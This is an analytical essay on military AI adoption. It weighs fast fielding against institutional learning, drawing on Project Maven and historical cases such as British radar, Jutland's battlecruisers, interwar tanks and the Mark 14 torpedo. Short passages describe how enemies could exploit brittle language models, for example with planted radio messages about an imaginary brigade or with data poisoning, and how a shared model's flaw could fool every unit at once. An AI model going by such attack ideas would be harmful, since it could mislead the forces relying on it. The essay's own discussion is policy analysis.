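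Their record shows that militaries can manage risky technology, but it is weaker evidence that they can manage AI at the current pace. The crew of a nuclear submarine runs much the same reactor every day for years, and the instruments quickly show when something is wrong. If a language model changes every few months, nobody has long to become the expert others should defer to. Researchers also chose to study these organisations because they were safe, so organisations that had accidents may have had many of the same habits. Ding thinks both theories take too narrow a view of accidents, and he puts more weight on how militaries buy and develop software.

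### Models in unfamiliar conditions

Weaknesses can also lie inside the AI model itself. A model learns from examples and may fail on inputs that differ from them, a problem engineers call brittleness. A soldier knows at once when a rifle has jammed, but brittleness is hard to spot because a model's wrong output often looks the same as its right output.

Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 test called HalluLens, in which leading language models made things up on roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. The results show that a model can write fluently about subjects on which it is unreliable. They do not show how often Maven is wrong, because the questions were not about military matters and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Kane and Chaudhry add that operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then work around it in the field. Hasty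 fielding can therefore lead operators to avoid a good system, as well as spreading a bad one.

An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. HalluLens found that models asked about things that did not exist invented answers up to 94 per cent of the time. An enemy might exploit this by planting radio messages about an imaginary brigade, hoping a model would invent its strength and location. HalluLens did not test this kind of deception, and a military system that must cite its sources would be harder to fool.

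Schneider makes the general argument in an opinion article, *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*. She expects limitations that seem tolerable in a laboratory to become dangerous in war, when enemies will attack models, their training data and their users. She fears that inexperienced users will then trust either all of the software's output or none of it. If she is right, an enemy could gain a lot just by making soldiers doubt a model that works properly.

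### When many units share one model

When units share a model, a fault in it affects all of them. Suppose 100 units each face the same new decoy, and any given model has a 1 per cent chance of falling for it. If every unit uses a different model and the models' errors are unrelated, an average of one unit will be fooled, and the chance that ten or more are fooled is less than one in ten million. If they all use the same model, the average is still one, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the decoy fools all 100. An army can survive the loss of one unit far more easily than the loss of a hundred. An enemy who discovers the shared model's weakness can also use it against all of them.

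Maven is moving the US military towards using shared software. James Mazol, a Pentagon official, said in September 2026 that the department was extending it to all the commands and to the National Guard Bureau. With shared software, one update can repair every copy and engineers can concentrate their testing on a single product, but these advantages depend on someone finding the fault before the enemy uses it.

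The dispute with Anthropic in 2026 showed how hard it can be to replace a shared model. The Trump administration blacklisted the company in February after it refused to loosen its limits on using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had nearly completed the switch, about eight months after it began the fight. In late October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said it was still unclear whether the replacements were adequate. Legal and contractual disputes caused part of the delay, so an emergency switch might go faster.

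Having eight suppliers should make the next dispute or outage less damaging. It protects less against a decoy that fools every supplier's model, which could happen because AI companies train on much of the same public data.

### The risk of standing still

A force that keeps its old methods can be fragile too. Its enemies have had years to study those methods, and its staff may be too slow to keep up with an opponent who uses AI well. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* warns that excessive pessimism about new technology is also harmful, because it stops a military from adapting to a conflict that changes faster than expected.

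Delay may also force militaries to rush later, in worse conditions. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, warns that militaries which fail to reform in peacetime may have to adapt under fire, with systems that nobody has validated. Research from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that slow bureaucracy and entrenched habits still hold back military AI in the United States, and that a total war with a rival such as China would remove most of these barriers. Reviews would then be shorter and mistakes more harmful. This is a good argument for starting early, when a failed experiment wastes money rather than losing a battle. It does not justify giving up the fallback or skipping the tests, which are also easier to run in peacetime.

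The Pentagon has also moved more slowly than its own policy requires. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its seven pace-setting projects and had not commented on their status. Delayed systems cannot have weakened units that have not received them, but Maven spread fastest during the war with Iran, when staff had the least time to check its results.

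### What would count against this view

A lack of visible failures in peacetime doesn't show whether fast fielding has built up hidden weakness, because people who believe it has would expect the same thing. Exercises in which umpires switch Maven off without warning would provide better evidence. If staff then planned and fought about as well as they did before they had Maven, AI would not have made them dependent in Schneider's sense.

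Militaries could also let skilled opponents jam and deceive their systems freely in trials. If haste causes weakness, as critics argue, rapidly fielded systems should fail more often in these trials than similar ones that took longer to approve. If the failure rates were the same, slower approval would be causing delay without improving safety. If a service with growing commitments and shrinking resources gave up older forces for AI, then fought a capable enemy successfully without having to restore those forces, that would count directly against Kuo's theory.

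## The case that institutions matter more than pace

In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft. Horowitz writes that Germany won the Battle of France because it had worked out how to use them together. People who think institutions matter more than pace similarly expect that the same AI software, fielded at the same speed, can strengthen a military that trains its people, keeps good data and corrects its mistakes, and weaken one that does none of this.

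### Money and the ability to reorganise

Horowitz set out adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He assesses each major innovation by its financial intensity and the organisational capital it requires. Financial intensity is how much money a military needs to adopt the innovation, which depends on the cost of the hardware and on whether the technology also has commercial buyers. Organisational capital is the capacity for internal change that adoption requires. A military needs a lot of it when an innovation changes what the force regards as its main job or threatens the people with the highest status, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

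Financial cost and the amount of reorganisation required together predict who will adopt an innovation. Nuclear weapons were expensive but required little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Carrier warfare required both money and reorganisation, and most navies gave up on it, relied on an ally or bought submarines and missiles to sink enemy carriers. When an innovation is cheap but requires a lot of reorganisation, newcomers tend to overtake established organisations. Horowitz's example is suicide bombing, which al-Qaeda adopted but older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not.

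The theory predicts that militaries will adopt some uses of AI more easily than others. In 2018 Horowitz classed Project Maven as easy to adopt, because software that reads drone footage threatens nobody's career and leaves the services operating much as before. Maven's growth to more than 100,000 users fits that prediction. He expected more resistance to swarms of cheap drones that might replace crewed aircraft. In 2016 the general in charge of the US Army's aviation centre explained why he did not want many more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." Steckler quotes the remark as an example of the culture that delayed the Army by a decade.

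If Horowitz is right, the uses of AI that a military can field fastest are often also the ones rivals can copy fastest. A longer lead would come from uses that require new career paths, units and doctrine, which a rule about installing models within 30 days does little to create.

### How a force fights with what it has

Adoption-capacity theory explains who adopts a technology better than it explains who wins with it. The political scientist Stephen Biddle studies who wins. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he sorted existing explanations of victory into three groups: larger forces, better technology, and better "force employment", meaning the doctrine and tactics an army uses to fight with what it has.

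Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) makes the case for force employment. He describes a "modern system" of land warfare that armies developed in 1917 and 1918 to survive artillery and machine guns. Soldiers take cover, hide, spread out and move in small independent groups while others fire to suppress the enemy. Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* describes how he tested the idea on three battles that seemed to favour rival explanations, then with statistics and computer simulations. In one of the battles, Operation Goodwood in 1944, British forces failed to break out of Normandy despite having far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans.

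In Biddle's account, according to Defence IQ's *Advanced ISR sensors and their impact on 'Military Power'*, numbers and technology magnify or dampen the effects of force employment. A drone that spots tanks does more damage to an army that parks them in the open than to one that hides them. A 2005 review of *Military Power* summarised his claim cautiously, giving force employment a role equal to that of numbers or technology rather than a bigger one.

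Ukraine is a hard case for Biddle. An April 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper argues that the technologies emerging there amount to a revolution in military affairs, a structural shift in how wars work. If cheap drones can find and kill soldiers who are dispersed and under cover, the modern system protects them less than it did. But both sides have these drones in huge numbers, so ownership alone cannot explain why one unit does better than another. Steckler cites an analyst's estimate that at least 80 per cent of a drone mission's success depends on the pilot's skill. That is one person's guess, but it fits Biddle's argument.

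### Being first or spreading it widely

Jeffrey Ding applies a similar argument to whole countries. He calls the belief that inventing a technology brings power the "innovation fallacy". According to Steckler's summary, Ding holds that a state gains a transformative military advantage through its ability to spread a technology. The claim matters most for general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have many uses but which each workplace has to adapt to its own work. Horowitz classes AI as a general-purpose technology.

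Suppose one military has the best planning software. It raises a staff's output by 50 per cent, but only 5 per cent of staffs can use it, so the military as a whole gains 2.5 per cent. A rival's cruder program raises output by 10 per cent, and 80 per cent of its staffs use it, for a gain of 8 per cent. By this reasoning, the number of staff who train on GenAI.mil is a better indicator of the military's gain than the number who have used it.

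Averages can mislead, though, because one codebreaking team's lead over its rivals may be worth more than a small improvement in every supply depot. Ding's argument therefore applies better to logistics, maintenance and staff work than to the few tasks that might decide a campaign.

### Why cheap prediction makes judgement more valuable

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2020) explain what a military needs besides the software. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether the shape under a tarpaulin is a missile launcher. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. AI makes prediction easier, which makes the other parts of a decision more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

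For example, suppose software estimates a 90 per cent chance, p, that the shape is a launcher and not a family's lorry. If destroying a launcher has value V and hitting the lorry does harm H, then, leaving the legal rules aside, a strike is worthwhile only if p × V is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means that p must exceed H / (V + H). A commander who thinks the harm is four times as great as the gain needs 80 per cent certainty and would strike, while one who thinks it is nineteen times as great needs 95 per cent and would wait. Better software can improve the estimate of p, but the ratio of harm to gain depends on politics, morals and the purpose of the campaign.

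Easier prediction also increases the number of these choices. Steckler reports an official's figures for American targeting, which rose from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 with image recognition, and to 5,000 after the language model Claude streamlined the work. If twenty officers each worked a twelve-hour shift, each target would get more than two hours of one officer's time at 100 targets a day, but less than three minutes at 5,000.

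Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to do well or badly according to the data available and the difficulty of the judgement.

| Data | Judgement | Example | What they expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Well defined | Logistics, administration | Machines can take over much of the work |
| Plentiful | Difficult | Intelligence, planning | People and machines work together |
| Sparse | Well defined | Targeting errors | Automation is risky, because the machine pursues a clear goal on poor information |
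| Sparse | Difficult | Strategy, command | People have the advantage |

Where leaders can specify the judgement in advance, AI lets them concentrate decisions at the top. Elsewhere, junior staff have to make more judgements themselves, so they need better education and a better grasp of the politics of a war. An intelligent enemy will then target those people and their data. It may poison the data, spread disinformation, divide allies or change the problem the software was good at solving. The published journal version, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), concludes that relying more on AI makes people more important in war.

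Data is the other complement, and militaries often lack it. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, points out that commercial AI developed amid enforceable rules and many repeated transactions, while war is rare, chaotic and full of deception. He expects militaries that adopt AI to create more orderly procedures so that it can work, which brings new administrative burdens. Steckler reports that the technology chief of the US Navy surface fleet's AI task force said the fleet captured only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produce.

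Goldfarb and Lindsay first made this argument before language models could draft a campaign plan or compare courses of action. These models now do some of the weighing that once seemed to require people, and their general knowledge partly makes up for sparse data. This weakens the claim that people will always judge better, but not the point that somebody has to decide what a campaign is for and answer for the result.

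### What slows the Americans down

Steckler sorts the obstacles to AI in the US military into eight kinds: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. He proposes removing some of these obstacles but modernising testing and oversight, and he objects to the Pentagon's deep cuts to its testing staff.

Even in a major war, he expects integration into units to take time. Ukraine's F-16 fighters are an example. The jets were a proven design, and top Ukrainian pilots started training soon after the United States agreed in May 2023 to send them. But the first aircraft arrived in August 2024, and it took several more months before Ukraine could fly them consistently.

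The Replicator programme shows how a hurried purchase can fall short. In 2023 the Biden administration promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, the programme had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against jamming in Ukraine. Units received them with no new doctrine. Without doctrine and training, people may reasonably choose not to use a new tool. In 2024, during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat.

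Branko Ruzic, a defence analyst, takes Replicator as a model to copy. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, his article for the US Army War College, he praises its willingness to accept a 70 to 80 per cent solution within two years. He compares three ways of buying military AI:

- **Compliance-optimised.** Western forces put reliability, legal review and documentation first, and typically take five to ten years to field a system.
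- **Battlefield-validated.** Russian manufacturers change weapons within weeks in response to operators' reports, and accept more technical failures and little ethical oversight.
- **Systematically extractive.** China moves commercial technology into its forces through permanent state channels and tries to combine Western sophistication with Russian speed.

Ruzic treats Ukraine separately. Volunteers, small firms and soldiers there work as one system, and he doubts that any country could reproduce this without a comparable threat to its existence. Other militaries could still borrow parts of it, such as having engineers work alongside combat units.

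Ruzic's evidence is uneven. The Russian case relies on Russia's own claimed hit rate for Lancet drones, and he infers the Chinese model from exercises, doctrine and official papers. The Chinese military also excludes young companies from many tenders, which fits that model poorly. His main conclusion is still about institutions, though it does not require favouring slower adoption. He thinks the United States could lose a future war despite having the better algorithms, because its opponents' organisations adapt faster.

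### Fielding fast and learning fast

Ruzic and Steckler disagree about Replicator partly because "speed" can mean two things. Fielding speed is the time from deciding to get a system to putting it in units' hands. Learning speed is the time from when a fault or enemy countermeasure appears to when equipment or practice changes across the force. Somebody has to notice and report the problem, somebody with authority has to act, and the units have to receive the change.

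The US Army twice paired Apache helicopters with drones, with very different results. In Iraq in 2006, Task Force ODIN kept experimenting with the pairing and upgrading it. The brigade's commander credited it with raising mission success from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. In the other case, the decade-long Shadow programme, commanders who left their drones behind had no good way to report this to anyone who could end the programme. The comparison is imperfect because the drones and missions differed and the commander was judging his own work, but it does show that an organisation can use a technology for years and learn very little from it.

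Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. This is tolerable because soldiers can discard whatever fails. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one of them told Steckler. That rule works for a cheap drone with a human pilot, but it would be a poor one for a program that helps an entire command choose targets.

The risk from faster updates depends on how quickly a military fixes the faults they introduce. Suppose each month's updates introduce 10 new faults, all equally serious. One military fixes half its outstanding faults every month and another fixes 5 per cent. The total eventually settles at the number of new faults each month divided by the share fixed, which is 20 faults for the first military and 200 for the second. Doubling the pace of updates adds another 20 faults for the first and 200 for the second. If each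 update brings both militaries the same benefit, the faster pace could leave the first better off and the second worse off.

At the original pace, the slow learner would have about 92 faults after a year, less than half its eventual total, so its members might think things were going fairly well. Good institutions reduce the number of faults that speeding up adds, but even the fast learner has more faults when it speeds up.

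### Do institutions come from using the technology?

Supporters of speed reply, with good reason, that militaries learn to fix faults by using the system. In the calculation above, faster fielding would then raise r as well as n. If doubling the pace also doubled the share of faults fixed, the military would end up with no more faults than before and would get the benefits sooner.

The history of FalconView supports the case for institutions. Fighter pilots in the US National Guard and programmers at Georgia Tech built this mapping and planning program for ordinary personal computers in the 1990s. The official alternative had run on a machine that took four people to lift. FalconView spread because pilots liked it and kept suggesting improvements, and by 2009 it had 45,000 military users. Officials who saw it as a threat imposed new requirements to slow it down. Grossman and three fellow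 reviewers discuss this history, which comes from an earlier book by Lindsay, in *Book Review*. One of the reviewers, Jacquelyn Schneider, concludes that local experiments need an institution that will adopt them.

Horowitz accepts that militaries get better with practice, but in *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, he explains that responsible use is hardest early on, when people know least. That favours starting soon on tasks where mistakes do little harm and waiting longer on others. Supporters of speed are right that a military cannot build the necessary skills entirely in advance, but the Shadow programme suggests that use alone will not produce them.

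### Recognising good institutions before the war

A more serious problem is that people may call an institution good only because it won. It is circular to call Germany's army adaptable because it beat France, then explain the victory by that adaptability. Horowitz acknowledges "a risk of tautology" in arguments about military culture, since it is hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried.

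The answer can also depend on the choice of measure. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups to gauge how flexible they were. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum, objected that size would be a better guide. An old but small group would count as rigid by age but flexible by size, so the same theory could make opposite predictions about it. This is less of a problem for Biddle, because an observer can see before a battle whether troops disperse and take cover.

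No single kind of organisation suits every conflict. Lindsay's book contrasts Britain's Fighter Command in 1940 with an American special operations force in Iraq. Central control suited Fighter Command's clear task of stopping German bombers, but the American force's fixed routines were poorly suited to a confusing insurgency. Enemies also adapt to the structure they face, so a good fit may not last.

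Supporters of the theory should commit to its predictions in advance, because otherwise it could explain any outcome after the fact. They should name the task and the opponent, and choose measures that do not depend on who wins. They could record how many days it takes to fix a fault after a unit reports it, what share of reports get an answer, how often leaders cancel a programme on users' evidence, and how many hours staff practise with and without the software. They should also compare AI with whatever did the job before, as Horowitz recommends, since the people it replaces make mistakes too.

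They would then need to state what they expect faster fielding to do. In their simplest forms, the three views predict different results.

| View | A force that learns quickly | A force that learns slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Speed wins | Gains | Gains |
| Haste builds up weakness | Loses | Loses |
| Institutions matter more | Gains | Loses |

Derek Reveron, another of the reviewers, asks whether war games could test Lindsay's ideas realistically enough that a military would not have to learn them in combat. For AI, organisers could first record how quickly several staffs correct their faults, then give them all the same new software on the same day and have skilled opponents attack them. If the staffs that correct faults quickly did no better than the slow ones over many such trials, that would seriously weaken the claim that institutions matter more than pace.

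## What earlier military innovations show about moving first

Until someone runs such trials with AI, the best evidence about moving first comes from past wars. Five well-documented cases allow a rough test of the three views. The relevant facts in each case are how fast the force moved, what it skipped or gave up, and what happened when it fought.

### Radar in the Battle of Britain

In February 1935 the physicist Robert Watson-Watt and his colleague Arnold Wilkins used a BBC radio transmitter to detect a bomber about eight miles away. When war began four and a half years later, Britain had about 20 radar stations along its coast. Watson-Watt got them built quickly by using radio technology that industry already had. He argued that the armed forces should accept the third-best design, because the second-best would come too late and the best would never come.

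Britain's early radar stations had serious faults. They tracked aircraft only over the sea, often missed those flying low, and gave poor estimates of height and numbers. But the Royal Air Force (RAF) knew about these faults and compensated for them. Volunteers with binoculars followed raids inland, and from late 1939 a second type of station picked up low-flying aircraft. Britain gave up little of value to fund radar. The main loss was a scheme for concrete dishes on the coast that amplified the sound of distant engines.

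Britain's air defence organisation was more mature than its radar equipment. It grew out of the network of observers, telephones and plotting tables that had defended London in 1917 and 1918. In 1936, before the radar chain existed, pilots and controllers at Biggin Hill, an airfield near London, began practising how to guide fighters to a moving bomber formation using only position reports. By 1940, radar operators were telephoning their sightings to a filter room, where staff compared reports from neighbouring stations and settled on a single track. The filter room passed that track to operations rooms, where controllers directed the fighters by radio.

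Rehearsal did not remove every fault. Three days into the war, a false alarm sent fighters up from several airfields, and Spitfires shot down two British Hurricanes, killing one pilot. The RAF then hurried to fit its aircraft with devices that marked them as friendly on radar. It had ten months to correct its mistakes before the Germans attacked in strength.

In the Battle of Britain, Fighter Command lost roughly 1,000 aircraft and the Germans nearly 1,900, and Germany never won the control of the air it needed for an invasion. Germany had radar too, some of it better made, but no comparable system for guiding fighters to the aircraft it detected. The British system worked much less well at night, because pilots could not see enemy aircraft in the dark, even after being guided close to them. German bombing, mostly at night, killed more than 40,000 civilians between September 1940 and May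 1941.

Supporters of speed can reasonably cite Britain's radar, since a better system in 1942 would have been no use in 1940. But Britain rushed only the equipment. It spent years on training and procedures and kept observers who could work without radar.

### Battlecruisers at Jutland

Battlecruisers carried a battleship's guns but had thinner armour, which made them faster. Britain launched the first, *Invincible*, in 1907, during a naval race with Germany. According to *Weight of Shell Must Tell* (MacKay, Price and Wood, 2016), by May 1910 the Royal Navy had commissioned seven modern big-gun battleships and three battlecruisers, while Germany had just commissioned its fourth such battleship.

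MacKay and colleagues defend the decision to build many ships quickly at the expense of armour. They rely on the square law, which the engineer F. W. Lanchester published in 1914. It gives a fleet's fighting strength as q × N², where N is the number of ships and q is the effectiveness of each. N is squared because a larger fleet fires more shells and also makes its enemy spread its fire over more targets. In 1906 an Admiralty committee considered a fast battleship with full armour but called the idea premature. It found that three would cost as much as four ordinary battleships. By the square law, each of the three would have had to be 16/9, or nearly 1.8, times as effective as an ordinary battleship to make up for the missing ship.

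Some officers also wanted the guns to fire faster. Each shot needed charges of cordite, a propellant that burns violently. Crews hoisted the charges to the turret from a magazine deep in the ship. Closed cases and safety doors protected the magazine from a fire in the turret. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, describes how crews opened cases early, stored spare charges unprotected and removed most of the doors.

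The British and German fleets met at Jutland, off the Danish coast, on 31 May 1916. Three British battlecruisers, *Indefatigable*, *Queen Mary* and *Invincible*, blew up after only a few hits each, killing about 3,300 men. Brooks (2016), in *The Battle of Jutland*, lists 14 British ships lost and 11 German. He counts 6,768 British killed and wounded, of whom 6,094 died, and 3,058 German, of whom 2,551 died. The archaeologist Innes McCartney estimates in *Jutland 2016* (2016) that the battle killed nearly a tenth of the sailors present.

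Historians still disagree about why the three ships exploded. An internal Navy document from that year, The National Archives' *Private Navy Report on the Loss of the Indefatigable 1916*, blamed the handling of the charges, which had left "a direct train of Cordite" between turret and magazine. Lambert (1998), in *"Our Bloody Ships" or "Our Bloody System"?*, notes that nearly all authorities agree on only one point, that the armour was inadequate. But he too blames crews for stacking cordite in the turrets to fire faster, according to the summary in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*. Brooks points to the propellant, because British cordite fires were more likely than German ones to become magazine explosions.

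Of these explanations, only the handling of the charges fits the critics' case against haste. The Navy had knowingly accepted thin armour in exchange for speed and guns, and the propellant was volatile because of its chemistry, which haste does not explain.

The survival of the battlecruiser *Lion* is some evidence that propellant handling mattered. Its chief gunner, Alexander Grant, had insisted on the old precautions. A German shell wrecked one of its turrets and started a fire that killed most of the men there. *Lion* survived, while *Queen Mary*, a ship of very similar design, did not. This is only one pair of ships, and an order to flood the magazine also helped save *Lion*. The Germans had already learned of the danger in January 1915, when a fire swept through two turrets of one of their battlecruisers. They then limited the propellant kept in turrets and redesigned the doors.

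The shortcuts also undermined the case for numerical superiority. MacKay and colleagues apply the square law to turrets because an enemy normally destroys a ship's guns one turret at a time. They concede that the balance shifts towards Germany if a fire in one turret can destroy the whole ship, since one hit may then remove four turrets.

The emphasis on rate of fire did not produce more hits. Brooks credits the British battlecruisers with about nine hits in the opening chase, while their opponents scored at least 35. He puts much of the blame on the British commander, David Beatty, who went into action with six battlecruisers against five and left four fast battleships too far behind to help at first. If all the ships had been equally good, the square law would have given Beatty an advantage of 36 to 25, or about 1.4 to 1. With the four battleships, it would have been 100 to 25, or 4 to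 1.

Even so, the German fleet returned to port and Britain still dominated the North Sea. Building fast had given the Royal Navy enough ships to absorb its losses. Its heavy loss of life probably came from a mixture of command errors, unstable propellant and safety shortcuts, but nobody has established how much each contributed.

### British and German tanks

Britain was also early with tanks. In 1927 its army formed the world's first fully mechanised combat brigade. Kuo's conference paper *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (2021) uses British armour as its main example of an innovation that weakened a force. The case meets the condition in his theory because the army's commitments were growing while its resources shrank. The empire had reached its greatest extent, but within two years of the 1918 armistice the army had fallen from 3.5 million men to 350,000.

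British tank enthusiasts proposed brigades made up almost entirely of tanks, which would need little help from infantry or artillery. These forces did badly in exercises. In 1927 the experimental force failed to take its objective because an infantry division marched overnight and got there first. In 1928 a similar force fought a more traditional one to a stalemate, and in 1934 a third mechanised force lost to infantry who blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns. The Royal Tank Corps blamed the 1934 defeat on the force's commander instead of the idea. The last pre-war design for the British armoured division had one infantry battalion, but four became standard during the war.

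The German army considered radical schemes, including a small, highly mobile professional army and a guerrilla defence of the homeland. It dropped the professional army scheme when a crisis in 1923 exposed flaws in the plan's assumptions, and the guerrilla scheme when its tactics failed in exercises. It then added tanks to a force in which infantry, artillery and engineers still worked closely together.

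The two armies met in North Africa in 1941. British forces usually had more tanks, guns and infantry, but they lost a series of battles over the next 16 months. German units drew British tanks onto concealed anti-tank guns, and the British artillery that could have suppressed those guns had no standard method of supporting fast-moving tanks. The British did better from July 1942, as they went back to combining infantry and artillery. Before the Second Battle of El Alamein that October, they spent almost two months rehearsing attacks much like those of 1918. Their commander, Bernard Montgomery, told his medical services to expect 13,000 casualties, and his forces suffered 13,110.

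Kuo makes a strong case that the army explained away the results of its own exercises. The army's later recovery is weaker evidence for his theory, because the return to older methods was not the only change. By Second El Alamein, the British had new American Shermans and about twice as many tanks as the German and Italian forces, which were short of fuel. Kuo replies that Britain had outnumbered its enemy in most of the battles it lost, so numbers alone cannot explain the improvement. He also accepts that only the British half of his comparison tests his theory directly.

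Searle (2023) offers a rival account in *The Great Doctrine Disaster*, finding that British thinking on tanks was coherent and innovative until 1935. Searle blames the army for then suppressing a new tank training manual, giving tanks to cavalry regiments instead of expanding the Royal Tank Corps, and replacing its coordinated manuals with scattered pamphlets. On this account, the enthusiasts did less harm than an army that could no longer agree on how to use its tanks.

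Neither explanation depends on how long the work took. Britain had two decades to develop its armoured forces, while Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden to own tanks, began producing them only in the mid-1930s. Kuo calls the British process rushed because the army committed itself before anyone had properly studied the threat from anti-tank guns.

Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, adds two American cases. The first compares how the Navy and the Air Force prepared for strategic air war with how they performed in Korea. The second is the "pentomic" division, which the Army designed in the 1950s for nuclear battlefields and replaced within a few years. The division never fought a war, so the evidence against it comes from peacetime.

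### Aircraft carriers

British leadership in carriers lasted only a few years. In 1918, the year the Royal Navy received the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, the government handed naval aircraft to the newly formed RAF. The Navy did not regain full control of them until 1939, so for two decades it had to develop carrier warfare with aircraft and many aircrew that belonged to a service with other priorities.

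The United States commissioned its first carrier, the *Langley*, in 1922 and made better use of the time. Officers tested carrier tactics in war games at the Naval War College, then at sea in large annual exercises. Joseph Reeves, who took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925, roughly tripled the number that *Langley* could operate, largely by parking them on deck and speeding up the crews' work. In a 1929 exercise, aircraft from the carrier *Saratoga* made a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal. The Navy also kept its battleships throughout these years, so it could have recovered if carriers had performed poorly.

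Japan was the first to gather six large carriers into one striking force, which attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Six months later, it lost four of them at Midway. Overy describes American carrier warfare as an imitation of the Japanese. That may be fair for the massing of carriers, but American carrier experiments went back to the 1920s. He also stresses numbers. The United States built more than a dozen large carriers during the war and trained far more pilots than Japan, which had relied on a small elite that it could not quickly replace.

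The Royal Navy's early start with carriers did not bring it a lasting lead, though the carriers were still useful. In November 1940, 21 slow biplanes from a single carrier put three Italian battleships out of action in the harbour at Taranto.

Supporters of speed can answer with Krepinevich's argument that mastering a technology first matters more than owning it first. Japan is then the harder case for them, because it mastered massed carrier attack before anyone else and its advantage lasted about half a year. This result fits the institutional view better, if industry and pilot supply count as part of an institution's strength.

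### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Navy did not rush the Mark 14, the most modern torpedo in American submarines when the United States entered World War II in December 1941. Its torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, began designing the weapon in 1931. The torpedo's secret magnetic exploder, which dated from the 1920s, was meant to detonate it beneath a ship's keel, where the hull is weakest.

The Navy had hardly tested the exploder. In 1926 it fired two live torpedoes with an early version at an old submarine, and one failed to explode. It did no more live tests against a target before the war. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, so officers were reluctant to destroy any. The Navy also kept the exploder secret from most submarine crews until war was close.

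The Mark 14 torpedo had three main faults, and the first helped hide the others. It ran about ten feet too deep, so it often passed harmlessly under its target. The magnetic exploder sometimes went off early or not at all. The backup contact exploder tended to jam when the torpedo struck a ship squarely, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail.

Submarine captains reported torpedo failures within weeks of Pearl Harbor. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the design, blamed the captains' aim and maintenance. In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood had torpedoes fired through a fishing net in Australia, and the holes showed how deep they ran. The Bureau accepted the finding that August. Almost another year passed before Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic exploder. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa*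 fired nine torpedoes from an ideal position at a stopped ship, and none exploded. Lockwood's staff then fired torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and dropped dummy warheads from a crane, which exposed the fault in the contact mechanism. Workshops at Pearl Harbor fixed it by making a lighter part. Submarines began taking the corrected torpedoes to sea at the end of September 1943, nearly 22 months after the United States entered the war.

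Institutional failure, rather than haste, kept a weakness in the Mark 14 torpedo hidden until war exposed it. Critics of fast fielding warn of the same outcome, but a slower programme would not have prevented it here, because the Navy had ten years to test the torpedo and didn't use them, and its specialists then resisted the evidence from users.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Pace | What the force skipped or gave up | Result in war | View it fits best |
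|---|---|---|---|---|
| British radar | Under five years from first test to working system | Better equipment | Helped defeat daylight attacks; weak at night | Speed wins, with help from good institutions |
| Battlecruisers | Built faster than Germany's | Armour and precautions against fire | Three ships exploded, but Britain kept control of the sea | Haste builds up weakness, if the handling of cordite was to blame |
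| British armour | Early start, with objections left unanswered | Cooperation with infantry and artillery | Repeated defeats until mid-1942 | Haste (Kuo) or institutions (Searle) |
| Aircraft carriers | Britain first, then overtaken | British naval control of aircraft | American and Japanese carriers dominated the Pacific | Institutions matter more |
| Mark 14 torpedo | Ten years of development | Live tests | Serious faults for almost two years | Institutions matter more |

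The successes differed from the failures more in how people handled bad news than in how many years the programmes took. Radar was developed quickly and worked, but the Mark 14 torpedo was developed slowly and still failed. The RAF knew what its radar could not do and posted observers to fill the gaps. The British army discounted three disappointing exercises, and the Bureau of Ordnance spent months blaming submarine crews for the torpedo's faults.

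It also mattered whether a force could still use its older methods. British air defence had people who could track aircraft by eye, while British tank brigades had lost the habit of working with artillery and had to relearn it during a war. Each of these points favours the institutional view, but the second also supports the critics of fast fielding.

### Why famous cases mislead

Historians tend to write about innovations because of how they turned out. Kuo cites a review by Adam Grissom, which found that researchers had studied only the reforms that made armed forces more effective. To correct this bias, Kuo chose to study a failure, but a case chosen because it failed cannot show how often innovations fail. The five cases here have the same limitation because they are also famous for their results.

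This kind of selection can make pace seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose 100 fast programmes and 100 slow ones each succeed half the time. Historians enjoy stories of bold reformers and stubborn bureaucrats, so they write up 40 per cent of the fast successes and slow failures but only 10 per cent of the rest. Their books would describe 20 fast successes, 5 fast failures, 5 slow successes and 20 slow failures. A reader would conclude that fast programmes succeed 80 per cent of the time and slow ones 20 per cent. If historians preferred cautionary tales about haste, slow programmes would appear more successful instead.

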